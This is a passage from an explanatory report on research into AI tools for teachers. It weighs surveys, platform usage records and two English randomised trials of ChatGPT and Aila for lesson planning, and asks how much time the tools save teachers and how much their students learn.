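# AI tools for lesson planning and feedback: what studies show about teachers' time and students' learning

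## What was reported in November 2026, and how to read the studies

Many teachers now use generative AI tools, which write new text on request, to draft lesson plans, quizzes, worksheets and comments on students' work. Schools hope that this will save teachers time and help students learn more. On 10 November 2026 the SCALE Initiative, a research group at Stanford University, published a review of the studies on both effects. In the review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that AI can save teachers time, but they found much less evidence that students learn more.

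They concluded that AI can shorten teachers' lesson planning with no detected fall in the quality of the plans. Teaching assistants who saw AI drafts or suggestions also gave more, and often better, feedback without spending longer on it. In one trial in Türkiye, however, giving teachers an AI tool lowered their students' intrinsic motivation (wanting to study a subject because it is enjoyable, interesting or important) and had no clear effect on test scores overall.

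Students who use AI to explain material or guide their practice sometimes learn more, and sometimes do no better than with a textbook or an ordinary practice website. Students can learn less when they have AI produce the work for them. They often enjoy working with AI even when they learn nothing extra from it, and nobody yet knows whether it can produce lasting learning gains.

The review rests on 52 papers whose designs allow conclusions about cause and effect. An earlier edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), had only 20, none of which tested a student-facing tool (one that students use themselves) in American schools. Of the 52, 42 concern student-facing tools, such as chatbots and AI tutors, and only 12 concern educator-facing tools, which teachers, tutors or teaching assistants use. Two papers count in both groups. The half of the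 review about teachers is therefore more positive but based on fewer studies. Some of those studies also have little to do with lesson planning, such as a 2018 trial of smart glasses that showed teachers which students were struggling. Just two of the 12 gave teachers a tool for preparing lessons, and the finding on planning time comes from one of them, a trial of ChatGPT in England.

Education Week, an American newspaper for schools, covered the review on the day it came out. Schwartz (2026) answered the question in her title, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, by writing that it "isn't so simple". Chalkbeat, an education news site, followed on 13 November with Meltzer (2026), *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*. The second half of that title, which appeared when readers shared the article, is misleading. It implies that students lose motivation because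 they find out that their teacher used AI, and the article's summary line makes the same claim. But nobody had told the students in the Turkish trial, as Walker and colleagues point out, although some may have guessed. The difference matters to schools because keeping quiet about AI would help only if the harm came from students knowing about it, rather than from worse materials or teaching.

The review includes one experiment on people's beliefs about who wrote their feedback. Morris and Maes gave 148 adults identical AI-written comments on a coding exercise, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People who saw the human label engaged somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

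### How a teacher plans a lesson with AI

Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lesson materials for schools in England, offers teachers an AI planning tool called Aila. Its guide, *How to use Aila, our AI lesson assistant* (2026), describes the steps. For example, a teacher planning a science lesson on dissolving for ten-year-olds types the lesson title and the key stage, which is a band of school years (Key Stage 2 covers Years 3 to 6, roughly ages seven to eleven). She can also name the subject or let the program work it out from the title.

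Aila then searches Oak's library for similar lessons and shows her the closest matches, and she can base her own on one of them. In a December 2024 description of the tool for the UK government, Oak National Academy said the library held about 10,000 lessons and that starting from an existing lesson makes the draft more accurate. A language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes the plan in sections covering what pupils should learn, what they should already know, common misconceptions, keywords, a starter quiz, explanations with practice tasks, and an exit quiz.

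The program pauses at several points so that the teacher can check the draft and ask for changes, such as simpler vocabulary, a local example or a harder task. When all ten sections are complete, she can download the plan, slides, worksheet and quizzes as editable files. Oak deliberately avoided making a tool that produces a lesson in one click, and it tells teachers to review and adapt the results.

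Other companies' tools work in much the same way. In Microsoft's *Lesson Plan Creation with AI*, the teacher fills in a form with the subject, grade level, language, a description and the length of the lesson. She can also attach her own documents or link the plan to official curriculum standards. Copilot returns an outline with objectives, materials and timed activities for her to edit.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no form and no lesson library, so the teacher has to supply the structure herself. For the English trial of ChatGPT, Roy, Aston and colleagues, in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, gave teachers a guide built around six uses:

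- finding ideas for activities
- getting practice questions
- adapting existing materials to a particular class
- writing model answers and mock exam questions
- getting explanations and worked examples
- checking understanding and heading off misconceptions

Few of these involve writing a whole lesson plan. Much of teachers' planning is fixing and adapting existing material, and a chatbot is adequate for that.

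The general and purpose-built tools are more alike than they look, since Aila ran on a model that ChatGPT users could also use. Oak added the lesson library, a fixed template, a long set of instructions to the model and a second model that screens the draft for unsuitable content. These additions can help or hinder teachers. Aila's main function is to plan a lesson from scratch, but teachers in a later trial did not always need to do that, according to *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, a summary by the Education Endowment Foundation, the English charity that funded the trial. A finding about ChatGPT may therefore not hold for Aila, or vice versa.

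Educator-facing tools also do other jobs. Some tools draft comments on student work. In one American university trial, teaching assistants marking essays received suggested comments that they could adopt, edit or discard. AI-assisted feedback is feedback that an educator gives after seeing such drafts. Other tools summarise progress. Teachers using ASSISTments, an online platform for setting assignments, could see how many students had finished an assignment, which gaps in knowledge were common, who might need extra help and which concepts to go over again. Others suggest what a tutor could write next to a student during a session.

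### From saved time to learning

Suppose a planning tool saves a teacher 40 minutes a week. Her students will learn more only if the materials are at least as good as those she would have made without the tool. Her lessons also have to improve, or she has to spend the 40 minutes on something that helps her students, such as marking or sitting with a pupil who has fallen behind. The improvement has to be large enough to change what the students know. Otherwise, she saves time but her students gain nothing. They may even learn less if she hands over thinking that used to make her lessons better.

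Each of these links needs its own measurement. Researchers can use diaries or usage logs to measure how long planning took. They can ask experienced teachers to rate the materials, preferably without telling them which ones AI helped to write. They need to observe lessons to find out whether teaching improved, ask teachers or track their hours to find out where the spare time went, and test students to find out what they learned.

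The English ChatGPT trial shows why researchers often stop early in this chain. The Education Endowment Foundation first asked for a trial with pupils' attainment as its main outcome. Roy and colleagues calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (a unit explained below) on a standard science test. But only about a third of that test would cover topics taught during the trial, so an effect of 0.2 on those topics would shrink to about 0.07 across the whole test. The number of schools needed rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting 0.07 would take roughly eight times as many, well over a thousand. The researchers instead planned for 58 schools and measured preparation time and the quality of materials. This was sensible, but it meant the trial could not have detected a learning gain.

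The Education Endowment Foundation warns that saving time does not necessarily improve planning or teaching, because teachers still have to check that AI materials are accurate, in a sensible order and right for their pupils. It also asks schools to consider what happens to teachers' expertise if a tool does all the planning. Planning lessons helps teachers learn their subject and foresee where a class will get stuck, so some of the time that AI saves may have been useful to them.

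Saving teachers time is worthwhile even if test scores don't change, since almost all the teachers in the Aila trial reported that lesson planning was a source of stress. But a claim about time saved needs different evidence from a claim about learning, and the two are easy to confuse in a headline.

Feedback tools can improve learning in fewer steps than lesson-planning tools. The comments have to get better, students have to act on them, and students have to apply some of what they learn to their next piece of work. A better second draft shows only that the student followed the advice, not that they can use it in new work.

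### Terms used in the studies

A randomised trial assigns people or schools to groups by chance, so that later differences can be attributed to the treatment. The Aila trial, which is not among the 52 papers in the Stanford review, randomly assigned teachers of Years 3 to 6 to use the tool or avoid it for ten weeks. If the teachers had chosen for themselves, more of those who liked technology or already planned quickly might have joined the Aila group, and nobody could have separated the effect of those differences from the effect of the tool. Researchers sometimes have to randomise whole schools. Roy and colleagues did so because teachers in the same department often plan together, and those with ChatGPT might have shared its output with others who were meant to work without it.

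Schechter and colleagues studied Coursemojo, a reading and writing program in which AI asks students questions and comments on their answers. Among 2,045 sixth-grade students in 12 American schools, those who used the program scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state English test than those who had standard lessons. The study was a quasi-experiment, which estimates an effect by comparing groups chosen to be alike rather than randomly assigned. Groups in such a study may still differ in ways that no one measured. For example, the classes that used Coursemojo may have had more energetic teachers.

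The comparison group consists of the participants who do not get the tool being tested, and what they do instead affects the result considerably. In the ChatGPT trial, the researchers asked them to use no generative AI, but acknowledged that this was no longer normal practice in 2024, when many teachers were already trying it. In the Aila trial, the comparison teachers could use any AI tool except Aila. The ChatGPT trial therefore measured what a chatbot adds to planning without AI, while the Aila trial measured what one more tool adds when teachers may already have others, which makes a benefit harder to show.

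Intention to treat means analysing everyone in the group to which they were assigned, whether or not they used the tool. If a tool saves each user an hour and half the group never opens it, an intention-to-treat analysis gives an average saving of 30 minutes. That average is close to what a head teacher needs to know before buying the tool for the whole staff. In the Aila trial, 81% of the teachers assigned to the tool used it at least once, but in an average week they used it for only about 7% of lessons. *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (Meltzer, 2026) described a more extreme case, in which most of the students offered an AI tutoring platform did not use it. The researchers did not compare the students who used the platform with those who did not. It would have been hard to learn much from that comparison, because students who choose to log on to a tutor are probably keener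 than the rest.

Researchers often give effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on the typical spread of scores among students, because a raw gain, such as eight points on a Tennessee test, means little to anyone who doesn't know how the test is scored. In a trial in Sierra Leone, students whose mathematics teachers built Google's Gemini into half their lessons for eight weeks scored 0.258 SD higher than students with ordinary lessons. On a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, that is a gain of about two and a half points. If scores follow the usual bell curve, it would move a student from the middle of the class to a little above 60th place out of 100, counting from the bottom. When an effect is described as not statistically significant, chance alone could fairly easily have produced it. The true effect may be zero, or it may be too small for that trial to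 detect.

An unaided test is taken without AI, so it shows what a student has learned rather than what the tool can do. The standard example is a trial in Türkiye, separate from the one on teachers, in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to Walker and colleagues, students with an unrestricted version got better marks during practice but then did 17% worse in exams without it. The practice marks alone would have made the tool look successful. A restricted version, which relied on guidance from teachers and withheld the answers, reduced the harm.

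## What teachers report and what usage records show

### How many teachers use AI, and for what

About six in ten American teachers have used AI for their work, and the share has stopped rising. The polling company Gallup found that 59% of school educators used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 teachers, put the figure at 62%. The research institute RAND asked a narrower question in 2025 and found that 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI in instructional tasks (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*).

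Most of the growth came between 2024 and 2025. Education Week's research centre found that 34% of teachers used AI in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). Use then held steady for a year, according to a November report (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). Gallup's figures also suggest that use held steady, since it had found 60% in 2024–25, although it drew its two samples from different panels.

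Some surveys found much higher use. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024–25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). That is 25 points above Gallup's figure for the same year. TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials, polled 11,500 school staff worldwide, and 80% of them had used generative AI, according to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026). That 80% includes 58% who used it regularly or occasionally and 22% who had tried it only once or twice.

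A single figure for "use" does not show how often teachers use AI. In the Ipsos poll, 44% of teachers said they did not use AI for planning or administrative work on any day in an average week, and only 8% said they used it on all five days.

Surveys in other English-speaking countries tend to find more teachers using AI than American surveys do, though their questions differ. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, which draws on polling by Teacher Tapp, found that most teachers in England used AI weekly by autumn 2025 and 12% had never used it. In *State of education*, by the National Education Union (NEU), a British teachers' union, 76% of members surveyed used AI for day-to-day work, up from 53% a year earlier. *Ready or not*, by New Zealand's school inspectorate (ERO), found that more than four in five teachers used AI, mainly for planning and preparation.

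Teachers mostly use AI to prepare materials and seldom use it for marking. Of the AI users in the Ipsos poll, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, and 52% had used it to plan lessons or units. Only 15% had used it for grading or written feedback. The British union found a similar gap, with 61% using AI to create resources and 7% using it for marking.

The Australian consultancy Learning First surveyed more than 4,000 teachers and school leaders in New South Wales. Its report, *New data shows school systems need to act on student AI use* (2026), found that three-quarters had used AI for work. About three-quarters of those users, or a little over half of everyone surveyed, had used it to develop curriculum resources. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a commentary by publicanpolicy, gives this figure as three-quarters of all teachers, which seems to mistake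 a share of AI users for a share of all teachers. Some of the teachers called AI "a real time saver" for planning. But Pearson and Jensen, who wrote the report, argue that general chatbots such as ChatGPT do not reliably reflect how students learn, and that AI helps only when specialists have built it for education and tested it thoroughly.

### What teachers do on two AI platforms

Usage records do not depend on anyone's memory. Researchers at Stanford have analysed them for two American platforms, MagicSchool and SchoolAI.

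MagicSchool offers teachers more than 80 tools for particular jobs, along with a general chatbot called Raina. In *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues studied the most active 5% of its American users between May 2023 and November 2025, about 87,000 educators. Raina accounted for about 18% of their threads, or separate conversations with a tool. Text Rewriter, which changes the length or reading level of a text, was second, and Writing Feedback, which comments on a student's work, was a distant third. The ten most popular tools accounted for more than 60% of all threads.

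Teachers' use of the tools varied by grade level. Elementary school teachers used Text Rewriter more than the chatbot, and they used tools for emails and administration more than other teachers did. Middle and high school teachers more often used tools for quizzes, worksheets and feedback. Writing Feedback and Text Rewriter each made up around 10% of their threads. Teachers whose pupils are still learning to write have few essays to comment on and may have many families to contact.

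These heavy users are not representative of teachers in general. Elementary teachers make up 32% of them, compared with 43% of all MagicSchool's American teachers and about 51% of teachers nationally, so the results give too much weight to the quizzes and essay comments of secondary schools. The group also leaves out people who tried the platform and were disappointed, since heavy users are those who found it worth returning to.

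Reaching the top 5% did not take very heavy use. The threshold was 52 days, or about one visit every two and a half weeks for a teacher who joined at the start. The other 95% visited on fewer days, though some had joined late and many may have used other AI tools.

Writing Feedback ranks third in the usage records, although marking comes near the bottom in the surveys. One likely reason is that the surveys count people, while the records count threads. A teacher who opens a new thread for each of 30 essays adds 30 to the total, but one who plans a week of lessons in a single conversation adds one. How often teachers opened a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how many of them rely on it or how much work it does for them.

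Martinez Claeys and colleagues also found that whole categories of specialised tools, such as those for feedback and assessment, had more threads than the chatbot. They took this as a sign that teachers find specialised tools more valuable. But they were comparing one chatbot with groups of several tools, and the records from SchoolAI suggest the opposite.

In *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues examined more than 150,000 messages that about 4,400 teachers sent to SchoolAI's ten chat assistants in October 2024. Among teachers who started more than one thread, 84% used the same assistant every time, and most of them used the general one. Teachers' choices probably depend a good deal on what a platform shows them.

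Leiva and colleagues also used a language model to sort the teachers' messages by purpose. In just over half, teachers asked the assistant to produce something, such as a lesson introducing the French Revolution. In another 31%, they asked for information or advice, such as what a cotton broker was, and in 15% they expressed a thought or feeling without asking for anything. About two in five messages concerned curriculum and content. The most common type of message was a question about the subject matter, so teachers were using the assistant to look things up as well as to draft materials. Requests to write things like emails to parents made up only 6%.

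Most of these exchanges were short, and 42% of the teachers started just one thread in the month. Teachers' conversations with the tool in the Turkish trial were also short, with a median of two messages, according to publicanpolicy.

The best evidence on how quickly teachers drop a tool comes from an earlier analysis of 9,000 American teachers who joined SchoolAI in August or early September 2024. According to GovTech's *Stanford Study*, 16% used it only once in their first 90 days. Another 43% were short-term users, 41% logged in on eight to 49 days, and about 1% logged in on 50 days or more. About a third used it in any given week.

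Neither platform's records show how long a task would have taken without AI, or whether the teacher used what the AI produced. A long thread might mean she was refining a good worksheet or struggling with a bad one. Researchers have had to ask teachers about time savings.

### Where the figure of 5.9 hours comes from

The most quoted estimate is that AI saves teachers 5.9 hours a week. It comes from Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey run with the Walton Family Foundation, an American charity. Gallup surveyed 2,232 public-school teachers online between 18 March and 11 April 2025, recruiting them from a nationally representative panel run by RAND and weighting their answers to match the country's teachers. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.5 percentage points.

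Gallup asked teachers whether they had used "any AI tools, like chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms" in their work that school year, and 60 per cent said yes. Adaptive learning systems, which adjust exercises to each student's answers, were in schools long before ChatGPT, so some of the teachers who said yes may never have used generative AI.

Gallup then worked out the time saved as follows:

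1. Teachers who had used AI said how often they used it for each of nine tasks.
2. For every task they did with AI at least monthly, they said whether it saved time, took more time or had no effect.
3. If it made a difference, they estimated the hours it saved or cost them each week, to the nearest half hour.
4. Gallup trimmed the most extreme estimates for each task, because some people had entered unrealistic amounts.
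5. It added up each teacher's savings, subtracted any extra time, and averaged the totals.

The sum covers only six of the nine tasks: making worksheets, making assessments, adapting materials, grading or giving feedback, analysing student data, and administration. Gallup left out the other three to avoid counting overlapping work twice. One of them was "preparing to teach", which includes planning lessons and was the most common use of AI on the list. The best-known figure for AI and teachers' time is therefore not an estimate of time saved on lesson planning, although it does include making worksheets, which is part of the same work.

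It also applies only to the 32% of teachers who used AI at least weekly. Monthly users estimated that they saved 2.9 hours, and 40% of teachers did not use AI at all. Averaged over all teachers, the saving was 2.3 hours a week in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 hours in schools without one.

Gallup equated a saving of 5.9 hours a week with "six weeks" a year. Over a 37.4-week school year, the saving comes to about 221 hours, which Gallup divided by a contracted 37.5-hour week. But teachers had told Gallup in earlier research that they worked 50 hours a week, and dividing by 50 gives about four and a half weeks.

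Some accounts of the figure dropped its qualifications. On Gallup's page, Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* said that weekly users "estimate" the saving, although its headline presented the saving as fact. Fortune (2025) kept the word "estimate", but the Walton Family Foundation's press release, *The AI Dividend* (2025), said that weekly users "save" 5.9 hours. The headline of TechSpot's *Majority of US teachers now use AI tools* attributed the saving to all teachers who used AI, though Gallup's averages imply only about three hours a week for that larger group.

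Ipsos got lower estimates in 2026, when it asked a single question about the total time saved. Of the 339 teachers in its poll who had used AI, 8% said it saved them more than five hours a week, 14% said three to five hours, and 34% said one or two hours. A further 29% said less than an hour, and 14% said it saved them no time.

Using the midpoint of each answer range, and counting "more than 5 hours" as seven, the Ipsos average is about 1.8 hours, well below the three hours implied by Gallup's survey. The Ipsos sample was small and the surveys were a year apart, so teachers' real savings may have differed. The method probably matters too, because adding up separate estimates gives teachers several chances to overestimate. The Ipsos survey was also biased, because it gave teachers no way to answer that AI made their work take longer.

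In its newer survey, Gallup asked 1,952 educators in July and August 2026 whether AI gave them more time for the parts of teaching that matter most to them. Of those who used AI, 13% said it gave them a lot more time and 51% somewhat more, while 29% saw no effect and 7% said they lost time (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*). Utecht, who writes about technology in schools, welcomed the result but pointed out that the survey recorded whether teachers felt they had more time and was not a time study.

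### How a weekly total can go wrong

Suppose a teacher uses AI for four of Gallup's six tasks and remembers how quickly it produced each draft, but forgets the time she spent checking and correcting it.

| Task each week | Saving she remembers | What she reports | Saving after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four worksheets | 60 minutes | 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| One quiz | 25 minutes | half an hour | 15 minutes |
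| Two simplified texts | 40 minutes | half an hour | 30 minutes |
| Ten emails to parents | 20 minutes | half an hour | 15 minutes |
| **Total** | **145 minutes** | **2½ hours** | **100 minutes** |

Rounding to the nearest half hour makes little difference here, because the errors mostly cancel out. Checking has a large effect because it takes 45 minutes in total: five for each worksheet, ten for the quiz, five for each text and five for all the emails.

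Her estimate contains another error that the table doesn't show. Before she had AI, this teacher simplified only one text a week. The second text may be good for her students, but it is extra work that takes her ten minutes even with AI. She counted it as a net saving of 15 minutes when it added ten, so her true saving is 75 minutes a week, half of what she reported. Over Gallup's school year, she would report saving about 94 hours but actually save about 47.

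The numbers are invented, and real teachers' estimates may be more or less accurate. Some teachers will correctly count the time they spend checking, and others will forget small savings. None of these surveys also timed the teachers at work, so their results can't be used to measure the error. Chris Agnew, who worked on the SchoolAI study, gave a general reason for preferring records: "humans are flawed at reporting our own behavior accurately".

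The average is also higher because Gallup asked about time only for tasks that teachers did with AI at least monthly. A teacher who spent an afternoon trying to make a usable quiz with a chatbot and then gave up would not have lowered the average. SchoolAI's records suggest that giving up early is common.

Gallup's advice that teachers must "invest" in AI to benefit from it has a similar weakness. Weekly users reported saving more time than monthly users. Practice may increase the savings, but teachers who save more time also have more reason to keep using AI. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it cannot show that a reluctant teacher would save 5.9 hours if her school persuaded her to use AI every week.

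The surveys' main weakness is that they have no comparison group, so each teacher has to estimate how long the same week's work would have taken without AI. In the English ChatGPT trial, which had a comparison group, science teachers' planning time fell by 31%, according to Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements*, which summarises an OECD report. At that rate, a teacher would have to spend 19 hours a week on Gallup's six tasks without AI to save 5.9 hours by using it. That is a lot to fit around a teaching timetable, although AI may speed up some of those tasks more than it speeds up planning.

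## Trials that timed teachers' lesson preparation

Unlike the surveys, two trials in England had comparison groups. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran both for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF). In summer 2024, it gave some science teachers ChatGPT and a guide to using it, and they recorded 31% less preparation time than those without it. In autumn 2025, it gave some primary teachers Aila, and they recorded 24% less preparation time than those without it.

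These trials are the strongest evidence that AI saves teachers planning time. Science teachers saved about 25 minutes a week on part of their timetable, and primary teachers saved 49 minutes across their whole week. Both savings are far below the 5.9 hours in Gallup's survey, though that figure covered more kinds of work.

### The ChatGPT trial

NFER recruited 259 teachers of Years 7 and 8, whose pupils are aged 11 to 13, and randomly assigned 34 of their 68 schools to each of two groups. Almost all the teachers were science specialists, with nine years' experience on average. Very few had been using generative AI to plan lessons, according to *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, an article by Poet and Aston, two of the NFER researchers. Asking half of the teachers to avoid it therefore changed little about how they planned lessons.

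The teachers were all volunteers, however. Of 173 schools that expressed interest, 76 signed up and 68 were eligible. Roy and colleagues expected these teachers to be more interested in AI than teachers in general, so the same offer might save less time in a school where staff were reluctant.

The ChatGPT group used the free version so that no teacher would have a better model than another. The free version ran on GPT-3.5 when NFER designed the trial, and OpenAI later added limited access to GPT-4o. Teachers now have much stronger models. The guide came from the consultancy Bain & Company. NFER asked the teachers not to use any other AI tool and not to do more preparation than usual for the trial. A teacher who already had slides for a lesson could teach from them.

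Teachers used ChatGPT for about a third of their Year 7 and 8 lessons, usually for only one or two activities in each. They most often asked it for quiz questions or activity ideas. They rarely asked it to improve its first answer, although Poet and Aston found that doing so made a big difference. Teachers who adapted texts successfully usually specified a reading age, because ChatGPT's normal style was too dense for many pupils this age. It was also poor at drawing diagrams, which science teachers often need.

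### The Aila trial

The second trial was larger, with 464 teachers in 108 primary schools, according to EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* (October 2026). EEF's project page gives 86 schools, which was the recruitment target. The teachers taught Years 3 to 6 and could use Aila in any subject. Schools could join only if they were not already encouraging staff to use Aila, according to NFER's information for applicants, *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*.

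Teachers in the comparison group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, but not Aila. NFER also asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website. Aila builds its plans from Oak's lessons, so teachers who had Aila could still get some of Oak's material through it.

Most teachers in the Aila group (81%) tried the tool, but they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and use fell over the ten weeks. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, teachers seldom needed to plan from scratch, had their own planning habits, and had to adapt what they downloaded before teaching from it. Many preferred other AI tools.

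In a survey after the trial, fewer than one in five teachers said that Aila had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning. The EEF suggests that many may already have been confident planners. But teachers used Aila for only one lesson in 14, and such light use is unlikely to change how they teach, however confident they are.

Use of both ChatGPT and the guide also fell during the first trial. The decline in use of the guide is unsurprising, because teachers needed it less once they had learned what was in it. The decline in use of ChatGPT is harder to dismiss, because these were volunteers whom NFER had asked to use it. In the final survey, 78% of those who replied said they would go on using ChatGPT, typically for only some lessons. However, only 68 of the 129 teachers in the ChatGPT group answered the survey's questions about benefits, and those who liked the tool may have been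 more willing to reply.

### How teachers recorded their time

Nobody followed the teachers with a stopwatch. In both trials they filled in a diary every week.

Teachers in the ChatGPT trial recorded how long they had spent preparing the Year 7 and 8 science lessons they taught that week. Time spent on a Sunday making a worksheet for a Thursday lesson therefore counted towards the week of the lesson. Preparation in the evenings and at weekends counted, but teaching, marking and administration did not. Schools received £100 for each participating teacher who completed all ten diaries.

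Roy and colleagues expected that learning to use ChatGPT might slow teachers down at first, so they set aside the first five weeks for practice and based the main result on weeks six to ten. If a teacher missed one or two of those later weeks, they planned to fill the gaps with her average for the other weeks in that period. For example, a teacher who recorded 60, 75 and 90 minutes and then stopped would count as having spent 75 minutes in each of the last two weeks.

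These diaries are more reliable than a survey such as Gallup's, because teachers only have to remember the past week. But they are still teachers' own estimates, and everyone knew which group they were in.

### From minutes to percentages

| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation counted | Science, Years 7 and 8 | All subjects, Years 3 to 6 |
| Weeks counted | Six to ten | All ten |
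| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Weekly time, comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 199 minutes |
| Weekly time, group with the tool | 56.2 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Difference | 25.3 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Time with the tool as a share of time without it | 69% | 76% |
| Share of lessons for which teachers used the tool | About a third | About 7% |

Each percentage is one group's time divided by the other's. In the ChatGPT trial, 56.2 divided by 81.5 is 0.69, so teachers with ChatGPT spent 69% as long as those without it, a saving of 31%. For Aila, 150 divided by 199 is just over 75%, and the published figure of 76% was presumably calculated from unrounded times.

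The EEF's summaries of the two trials don't show how far chance could have affected the results, because they give no confidence intervals (the range of savings that fit the data reasonably well). The EEF gives both results a "high" security rating, but this is a judgement of how well NFER designed and carried out the trials and doesn't indicate the margin of error.

The plan for the ChatGPT trial does allow a rough calculation of the margin of error. Roy and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Using data from an international survey of teachers, they equated this with 2.3 hours over five weeks, or about 28 minutes a week. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) would then be about ten minutes. Two standard errors either side of 25 minutes is a range of about 6 to 45 minutes a week, or 7% to 55% of preparation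 time.

The true interval may be narrower, because that calculation assumes preparation times vary widely from teacher to teacher. Still, the 31% figure is imprecise. The trial is good evidence that ChatGPT reduced the time teachers recorded, but weak evidence that the reduction was a third rather than a sixth.

The Aila trial had more schools and almost twice as many teachers, which would normally make its estimate more precise. The gain in precision depends on how much preparation times varied among those teachers.

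Roy and colleagues registered the ChatGPT trial only on 25 July 2024, when the ten weeks were over or nearly over. Researchers are supposed to register a trial before it starts, so that they can't choose their main measure after seeing which one gives the best result. The late registration is a minor worry here, because they wrote their plan before analysing the data and teachers' preparation time was the obvious thing to measure.

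### Why 31% does not mean that ChatGPT beat Aila

Only the ChatGPT trial compared its tool with planning without AI, so these figures cannot show that a free chatbot saves more time than a tool that specialists built for English schools.

In an invented example, a primary teacher spends 200 minutes a week on preparation without AI, 160 with ChatGPT, and 130 with both ChatGPT and Aila. Using both tools saves her 35% of her preparation time compared with using no AI, but only 19% compared with using ChatGPT alone. In the Aila trial, the more time the comparison teachers saved with other AI tools, the smaller the difference Aila could make.

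The ChatGPT trial is more useful to a head teacher whose staff do not use AI. By 2026 most teachers in England were already using it, so the Aila trial is closer to the situation of most schools.

The trials also took place more than a year apart and used different AI models. One covered a single subject in secondary schools, where departments often have lesson slides ready, and the other covered every subject in primary schools. To find out whether ChatGPT or Aila saves more time, NFER would have to randomly assign teachers to one or the other within a single trial.

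The minutes saved are also hard to compare. Teachers saved 25 minutes a week on preparation for only about five hours of teaching, and nobody knows whether ChatGPT would have cut preparation time for their other lessons by 31% too. Preparing lessons for an older class with exams coming up may be quite different work.

### Large savings from light use

The strangest thing about both results is how much time teachers saved with tools they seldom used.

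In the ChatGPT trial, the comparison group spent about 16 minutes preparing each hour of teaching. Teachers used ChatGPT in a third of their five hours of lessons, or 100 minutes, which would take about 27 minutes to prepare at that rate. To save 25 minutes, ChatGPT would have had to remove nearly all of that preparation, even though teachers typically used it for only one activity in each lesson, as Schools Week's *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%* also reported.

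The gap is wider for Aila. If the 7% of lessons that teachers planned with it needed an average amount of planning time, planning them would normally take 7% of 199 minutes, or about 14 minutes a week. But the Aila group saved 49 minutes a week, three and a half times as much.

Part of the explanation must be that these lessons would have taken longer than average to prepare. A teacher may need an hour to prepare a new topic, but hardly any time when she already has everything she needs. Teachers found Aila particularly useful for unfamiliar topics, so they probably used it for the lessons that would have taken longest. But for this to explain the whole saving, one lesson in 14 would have had to account for at least a quarter of all preparation time, and Aila would have had to reduce that time almost to nothing. That seems unlikely, because many teachers adapted its output before using it.

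Other things may have widened the gap between the groups:

- The teachers knew that the trial was about saving time. Those with the new tool may have rounded their hours down, and those without it may have rounded theirs up. Roy and colleagues themselves warned that teachers told to avoid AI might feel demoralised.
- Encouraging teachers to use Aila may have led some of them to use other AI tools more. Their diaries would show the time saved, but Aila would not have saved it.
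- Comparison teachers who normally took lessons from Oak's website had to look elsewhere for new ones, which may have slowed them down. Teachers in the Aila group could get similar material through the tool.

Only the first of these could apply to the ChatGPT trial, where teachers were not supposed to use any other AI but could use their usual websites.

The EEF points out that teachers who used Aila more also saved more time, even when the researchers left out the first week and the half-term break. Poet and Aston report that teachers who used ChatGPT for more lessons, and did well in a quiz on the guide, similarly spent less time on preparation than those who did not. These findings are consistent with the tools saving time, but teachers chose how much to use them, and those who work quickly with any software may have both used the tools more and finished their planning sooner.

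Random assignment makes it likely that being offered the tools and asked to use them caused the difference in recorded time, but it cannot show how much of it came from the tools themselves. It would therefore be too generous to credit Aila with all 49 minutes.

### What the minutes leave out

Teachers in the ChatGPT trial typically spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching tasks, or cut their overall workload. Their diaries covered only Year 7 and 8 science, so a teacher who saved 25 minutes on Year 8 lessons and spent that time preparing for Year 10 would be counted as saving 25 minutes, even though she worked just as long. This is less of a problem in the Aila trial, which counted preparation for every subject.

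Some benefits would not show up in a trial that measures only preparation time. Poet and Aston describe teachers who used ChatGPT to write extra practice questions on a topic their pupils found hard, or to simplify an explanation for a particular class. These teachers could prepare lessons that suited their pupils better in about the same time as before.

Three-quarters of the teachers who answered the final survey agreed that ChatGPT had a positive impact on their lesson planning. Poet and Aston's article describes this as a positive impact on "their teaching", which is a broader claim. Fewer teachers agreed that ChatGPT had helped them teach creatively (44%) or tailor their teaching to their pupils (42%).

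### Which teachers saved most

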